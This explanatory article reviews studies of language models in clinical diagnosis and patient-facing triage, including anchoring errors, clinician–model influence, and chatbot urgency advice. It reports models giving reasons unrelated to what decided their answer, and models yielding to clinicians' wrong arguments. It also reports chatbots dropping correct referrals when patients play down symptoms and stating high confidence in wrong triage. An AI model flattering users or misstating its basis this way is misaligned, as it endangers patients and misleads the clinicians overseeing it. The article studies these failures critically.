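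Even when a model's written reasoning contains no mistakes like this, the model may not have used it to reach the diagnosis. A model can write plausible reasons for an answer that something else determined, as Gemma did when researchers raised its race-linked feature. Researchers could test whether the reasoning affects the diagnosis by changing one step, for example by replacing "the swelling is in both legs" with "the swelling is in one leg", and letting the model continue from there. If the diagnosis never changed after such edits, a doctor would learn little about its basis from reading the reasoning.

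### Whether models and doctors make the same mistakes

Doctors' errors often follow known patterns. *Anchoring* means holding on to an early piece of information despite later evidence. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a patient with known epilepsy who collapses and whose heart tracing shows complete heart block. A model that answers "seizure" has anchored on the epilepsy. *Confirmation bias* means favouring evidence for a diagnosis already in mind.

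Recent models still make errors that look like anchoring. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a patient who was taking two drugs that prevent infections in people with weakened immunity. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assumed that the patient had HIV and settled on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that often accompanies HIV. The patient was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs after a transplant for lymphoma. The lymphoma had since returned. HIV was a reasonable first guess, but the model treated it as fact and also used it to explain the abnormal blood results.

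*Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes* (Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors in models' readings of real cancer notes. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, GPT-4 made a reasoning error in 23% of its interpretations, most commonly confirmation bias or anchoring, which were also the errors most strongly associated with advice that contradicted clinical guidelines. The reviewers found the errors by following the model's written logic, so the results show that the text resembles biased human reasoning, but not that the same process produced it. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) argues that models make such errors by reproducing statistical associations from their training data, whereas clinicians make them by relying on mental shortcuts.

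Adding a misleading hint to a question avoids this problem, because researchers can directly measure how the answers change. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,273 medical licensing questions in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*. GPT-4 resisted the hints fairly well, while Llama 2 and a medical version of Llama lost far more accuracy. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an August 2026 report from RSNA News, describes a similar experiment with radiology questions. These experiments show that hints can mislead models, but researchers would have to give doctors the same questions to show that models and doctors share a weakness.

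Even then, a model and a doctor could both be prone to anchoring and still go wrong on different patients, because they fix on different details. What matters for safety is how often both are wrong about the same patient, and Zöller and colleagues' figures allow an estimate. The model that missed the fewest diagnoses missed 34%, and an individual physician named the right one in about 30% of those cases. Both therefore missed it in

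0.34 × 0.70 ≈ 24%

of all cases. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, the figure would be 0.34 × 0.49, or about 17%. Models and physicians thus miss the same cases more often than chance would predict, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. But in 76% of cases at least one of them had the right diagnosis, compared with 66% for the model alone and 51% for the physician alone.

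To benefit from this, someone has to pick the right diagnosis from two lists. Zöller and colleagues scored each diagnosis by dividing the weight of its source by its position on the list, then added up the scores across lists. Suppose a physician lists a lung clot first, one model lists pneumonia first and a clot second, and another model lists heart failure first and a clot second. With equal weights, the clot scores 1 + ½ + ½ = 2, while pneumonia and heart failure score 1 each. The method works because the right diagnosis tends to appear on more lists than any one wrong diagnosis. Groups that combined physicians and models were more accurate than either alone, and adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

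Models' and clinicians' errors can overlap more on other tasks. *Automated identification of radiotherapy treatment sites from unstructured physician notes* reports that Llama 3.3's mistakes overlapped notably with those of human experts, apparently because both misread the same ambiguous notes. On such a task, a doctor who checks the model's answer against the note may repeat its mistake.

### How doctors and models influence each other

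In Zöller and colleagues' study, the physicians and the models answered independently of each other. In a clinic, the doctor usually reads the model's answer before deciding, or includes her suspected diagnosis in the prompt.

A 2023 trial in *JAMA* by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested how a model's errors affect clinicians' diagnoses. The 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time on their own and slightly more often with help from a reasonably accurate model. When the researchers showed them predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray influenced each prediction, which should have exposed the bias. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to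 chance.

Clinicians can also influence models' diagnoses. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model diagnosed a case alone, then after seeing an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps, and then after seeing the list of an imaginary inexperienced clinician who had missed the diagnosis. The researchers instructed the model to do its own analysis each time.

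After seeing the expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Much of this gain could be copying, since the list contained the answer. After seeing the inexperienced clinician's list, they included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average, with results ranging from a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to almost no change for Gemini 3 Pro.

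The inexperienced clinician also recommended harmful next steps, which experts had graded by severity. Of the steps that could lead to a patient's death, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once in 20 attempts, GPT-5 with high reasoning 26% and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11%. A doctor who asked only once would see fewer of these steps repeated, but she might mistake a repeated step for independent support of her plan.

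Lopez and colleagues then had the clinician argue with the model. The clinician argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model had chosen the right one.

| Model | Switched to the right diagnosis | Switched to the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% |
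| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% to 27.5% | 5.6% to 7.3% |
| Qwen3-80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% |

An ideal colleague would score 100% in the first column of figures and 0% in the second. GPT-4o gave way to nearly every argument, so a clinician could learn nothing from its agreement. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to mislead but also much harder to correct, and the gap between its two scores shrank from about 41 percentage points to about 20. By that measure, reasoning did not make it better at telling good arguments from bad ones. However, the two columns come from different cases, and the cases a model first got wrong were probably harder.

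Whether the clinician gave reasons also mattered, but the effect differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis more often when the clinician supplied reasons for the wrong one (45.7%) than when the clinician simply asserted it (16.5%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, giving up the correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time when the clinician supplied reasons and 73.9% of the time when the clinician did not.

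One simple remedy is for the clinician to begin her message by saying that she is not confident in her reasoning. With this warning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the diagnoses they had lost, and Sonnet did better than it had alone. The models still benefited from expert advice. However, the warning did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps, and the doctors who most need to give it may not realise they are wrong.

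Lopez and colleagues also suggest that doctors ask an easily swayed model for its diagnosis before telling it their own. The model could still sway the doctor, since the *JAMA* trial shows that clinicians follow bad predictions too. It would be safer for the doctor to write down her diagnosis, get the model's without revealing hers, and then compare the two. This takes more time, so a hospital could reserve it for difficult or dangerous cases.

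### Rules that rely on human oversight

Several laws depend on people to catch a system's errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too much on a machine) and override the system. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and AI that triages emergency patients. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems.

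Being able to override a system helps only if the overseer can tell when to do so. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial were free to reject any prediction, but many still followed the biased ones. Explanations alone don't solve this, particularly written ones that may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

Sharing concepts with a model can both help and hinder the doctor who oversees it. She will probably notice a diagnosis that makes no sense to her, but if the model makes a mistake she would have made, or repeats one from her message, its answer will look right to her. A hospital could measure how well oversight works by adding cases with known errors to a training session and counting how many of the errors its doctors catch. The cases should include errors that doctors commonly make, since a test of only bizarre errors would overstate how much protection the doctors provide.

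## Patients describing their symptoms to AI systems

In a hospital, a doctor can compare a model's answer with the patient, but someone who describes symptoms to a chatbot at home usually has nobody to check the description or the reply. For the exchange to work, the model has to match the patient's words to the right medical concept, and its answer has to give the patient a correct idea of what may be wrong and what to do.

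Suppose a 67-year-old man types, "I keep getting dizzy." Some people use "dizzy" for a spinning sensation, which often comes from the inner ear. Others mean that they nearly faint, which can result from a drug or a dangerous heart rhythm, or that they are unsteady on their feet, which can be a sign of a stroke. This man means everything goes grey when he stands up, and he started a new blood pressure tablet last week. A model that assumes he means spinning could advise him about the wrong condition, even if it has accurate information about all of them.

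The patient can also misunderstand the reply. The model might correctly answer that he probably has "postural hypotension" and should get urgent help if he has "syncope". If he doesn't know that syncope means fainting, he could faint the next morning and not realise that the warning applied to him.

Researchers can distinguish a failure of the model's concept from a failure of the conversation by giving the model all the facts at once. If it then gives the right advice, the problem was in the conversation, perhaps because nobody asked about standing up or new tablets. If the advice is still wrong, asking better questions would not have corrected it.

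### Matching everyday words to medical terms

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) collects terms from nearly 190 medical vocabularies and gives each concept a code, so "breathlessness" and "shortness of breath" have the same code. Azam, Jiang and Bernard (2026), in *Normalizing Health Concepts with Biomedical Embedding and LLMs*, tested whether language models could help match ordinary phrases to these codes. They took 102 phrases from tweets about COVID-19, such as "breathing has become a full-time job". A language model turned each phrase into a standard medical term, and an encoder then found the closest match among 3.59 million UMLS terms.

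With GPT-4o mini, 98.0% of the phrases got the right code, compared with 88.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the seven models. Looking up the exact phrase worked for only 23.5%.

The models evidently handle colourful descriptions well, but the phrases covered only two symptoms, breathing difficulty and fever. The researchers left out 54 phrases about losing taste or smell, because such a phrase can require two codes and their method returns only one. The method would also assign a single code to "dizzy", when the right response is to ask what the person means.

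Converting a phrase to a code can also discard a detail that matters. The method converted "temp drifted up into the 99s" to "fever". Doctors commonly set the threshold for fever at 100.4°F, so many of them would conclude that this person didn't have a fever.

### A trial with 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested the whole exchange between people and LLMs in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine they were the patient, choose a level of care and name the conditions they had considered.

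The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, working alone | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care, working alone |
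|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

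On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation with participants, a drop of 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the larger drop came after the models had made their suggestions.

Part of the first drop may simply reflect different questions, since the researchers explicitly asked the models for conditions, whereas a participant might only have asked whether to see a doctor. The second drop is harder to dismiss. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

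Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

In another pair of conversations, two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Emergency care was correct, because the scenario was a bleed around the brain. The researchers present this as inconsistency between similar messages. But only the second participant said the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of such a bleed, so the model was right to treat the messages differently. It should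 have asked the first participant how the headache began. Even without knowing this, advising rest was also a failure of the model's medical judgement, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can mean meningitis.

The results for levels of care suggest the same mixture. Even when the models worked alone and had every fact, they chose the wrong level 44% of the time, and better conversation can't fix those errors.

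The participants weren't ill, and they could read their symptoms from a written description. Real patients have to put a sensation into words themselves, which is probably harder. But they also have more reason to try, and they can answer questions that the description doesn't cover. The models all date from 2024, and newer ones may generate better questions.

Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, would not have revealed these failures. The models scored above 80% on some groups of related exam questions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but it did well on different scenarios than people did.

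### Advice about urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the chatbot's first independent safety test, by researchers at Mount Sinai's medical school. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care and whether someone played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was. In more than half of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the physicians did. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also overstated urgency, advising a doctor's visit in roughly 65% of non-urgent cases, according to Digital Health Insights (2026).

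An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT (OPB, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). The company had also said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer doesn't help much, because a person deciding whether to go to hospital needs good advice whatever the product's official purpose.

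The objection about realistic use is stronger. In the test, the chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording and the form of the answer. The emergencies in the table are the four cases with an unambiguous emergency label.

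| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's own style | Letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |
| Patient's own style | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |

The free-text answers did worst partly because the scale had no level between its highest, "emergency department now", and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. One case described symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The models typically advised the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two models that graded the answers often scored this advice at the lower level. Every free-text answer counted as too low was of this kind, and none advised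 the patient to wait longer.

The scale can't explain the original result, because ChatGPT Health had answered in letters. Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced the headline figure of 51.6% to 33 of 64 answers that rated the urgency too low. All 64 were about the same four cases, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. A co-author of the replication, the physician who reviewed its cases, did not think the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences. So the headline figure depends heavily on a judgement about asthma that doctors disagree on. The other five low ratings were among 32 answers about ketoacidosis, which is still worrying because ketoacidosis can kill.

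Fraile Navarro and colleagues also point out that ChatGPT Health rated only one of the four cases too low in its unaltered version. This is limited reassurance, because the chatbot rated the asthma case without test results too low in 15 of 16 versions, and the unaltered version happened to be the exception.

About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had to check or report. The researchers consider this a reasonable way to open a conversation, and the reviewing physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. But conditional advice works only if the patient follows it, and Bean's participants often failed to act on correct suggestions. A patient with ketoacidosis who remembers "be seen today" but forgets to check his ketones could wait at home for hours.

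A chatbot's stated confidence is almost no help in identifying dangerous answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated the urgency of a psychiatric emergency 23 times and reported high confidence every time. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings.

### Patients who play down their symptoms

Chatbots can also give the right advice and then abandon it when the patient objects. British researchers tested five free chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, on seven invented patients with signs of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* (2026), a Romanian news report, describes the results, which the team presented at a European respiratory congress. When the simulated patient accepted the advice to see a specialist, the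 chatbots kept to it in all 350 conversations. When the patient insisted that the problem wasn't serious and refused tests, the chatbots kept to it in only 225 of 350 (64%).

One patient said he had already fallen asleep at the wheel. When he played this down, the chatbots kept the right recommendation in 32% of conversations.

Depending on the chatbot, lifestyle tips replaced the referral in about a quarter to a half of the conversations with reluctant patients. The medical facts were identical in both versions, so a missing concept can't explain the difference. A doctor also has to accept a refusal, but she can still repeat that the patient needs the test and shouldn't drive. The patients were simulated, so these figures may not match how often real people talk a chatbot out of its advice.

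### Whether the patient understands the answer

A chatbot or health app may also have to explain measurements, some of them uncertain. Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026), in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, had three language models summarise 500 artificial records of menstrual cycles, sleep and heart rate. Some readings were missing or uncertain. A faithful summary might tell the user that her cycle "may be irregular", while an unfaithful one would state that it is. For each summary of an uncertain record, the researchers calculated

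uncertain claims stated as definite / all uncertain claims

If a summary makes four such claims and states one as definite, it scores 0.25. The average score was 0.297 with a basic prompt. It fell to 0.263 when the prompt told the models to preserve uncertainty and stick to the record, and to 0.248 when they also received plain definitions of medical terms. In every condition, at least half of the summaries scored zero, so the problem was concentrated in a minority.

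Software classified claims as definite or not by searching for words like "may" and "likely", and nobody compared its classifications with human readers' judgements. A model could improve its score by adding "may" to every claim, which would make the summary useless in another way.

The same instructions also changed how alarming the summaries sounded. On a scale from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming), GPT-4o's average rose from 0.170 to 0.227 with the stricter prompt and fell to 0.179 when the model also received definitions. The researchers call this measure "urgency misalignment", but it is only one language model's rating of tone, so it can't show whether a summary made a harmless reading sound dangerous or gave a worrying one proper emphasis.

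The stricter prompts made the summaries harder to read, which could cost the patient more than the extra precision gains. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, found a similar problem in answers to medical questions. They used the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

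Physicians' answers had an average reading grade level between 11.5 and 12.5, about the end of secondary school. Answers from larger models such as GPT-5 and Claude reached 16.9 to 17.6, or university level. The grade-level formula is crude because it doesn't account for whether readers know the words. "Your ptosis is mild" has four words and five syllables, so it scores 0.7, below first-grade level, although few adults know that ptosis means a drooping eyelid.

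### Illnesses with no exact medical equivalent

Translation is hardest when medicine has no matching category. Psychiatrists use the term *cultural concepts of distress* for the ways a community experiences, names and explains suffering. One example in DSM-5 is the khyâl attack, or "wind attack", which Cambodians describe. The symptoms can include dizziness, breathlessness and a pounding heart, as in a panic attack, but the person may specifically fear that a windlike substance is rising through the body and could cause death.

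Suppose a Cambodian woman tells a chatbot that she gets dizzy when she stands up and thinks it is a wind attack. If the model recognises the concept, its reply could include questions about what she fears will happen and about possible physical causes. If it translates the term straight into "panic attack", it might point her to a useful treatment, but assuring her that panic is harmless wouldn't address her fear of the wind. If it doesn't recognise the concept at all, it might offer advice about intestinal gas. But a model that recognises the term and doesn't check for physical causes could overlook an abnormal heart rhythm.

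The studies here offer very little evidence about which of these responses is most common. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions with symptoms that people could describe without specialist terms. Singh and colleagues put exam cases into a "cultural voice" that changed the patient's metaphors but kept the original diagnosis, so every account had an exact clinical equivalent. The method for coding tweets always returns the nearest existing term, even when the match is poor.

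A proper test would need cases written with people who use these concepts and clinicians who treat those people. It should give each case with and without the cultural term, to see whether the term changes the advice. It should also include some made-up terms, because a model that accepts any unfamiliar illness could appear to recognise a real one.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is for the chatbot to ask about missing facts. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. In Fraile Navarro's tests, 37% of free-text answers included at least one question for the patient, but the tests ended before anyone could reply, so they couldn't show whether the questions were the right ones or whether the replies would have improved the advice. The researchers propose scripting the patient's replies in advance.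 That would test the model's questions, but only a trial with people would show whether patients answer them usefully.

Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that compared patients' intentions and actual care after they used a dedicated symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. Some people would have changed their minds anyway, so a randomised comparison like Bean's would be more convincing.

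Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition may be from how soon it needs treatment. GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable answers in 90.0% of cases with this instruction, compared with 74.2% for its ordinary free-text answers. But the same model reached 86.7% without the instruction when it only had to answer with a letter, a difference of two cases out of 60. The researchers ran the test with this instruction only once.

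Fixed referral rules don't rely on the model's judgement about when to send someone for help, but they need a reliable trigger. ChatGPT Health was supposed to direct users at high risk of suicide to a crisis line. The Mount Sinai team found that these crisis-line alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk cases than when users described how they would harm themselves. A rule for dizziness could send users to emergency care if they have fainted or have sudden weakness on one side, provided the chatbot asks about both.

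Barone and colleagues had models rewrite physicians' answers to patients instead of composing their own. The rewritten answers were easier to read and stayed close to the originals, and patients consistently preferred them for clarity and tone. The researchers measured closeness by embedding similarity, which they acknowledge can miss a wrong dose. Patients' preferences also don't show that they understood the answers.

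Doctors often check understanding by asking patients to repeat the plan in their own words. A chatbot could do the same, for example by asking the man with the new tablet what he would do if he blacked out. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without this step and compare what they later decide to do. This would directly test whether the step helps people use the kind of correct suggestions that Bean's participants missed.
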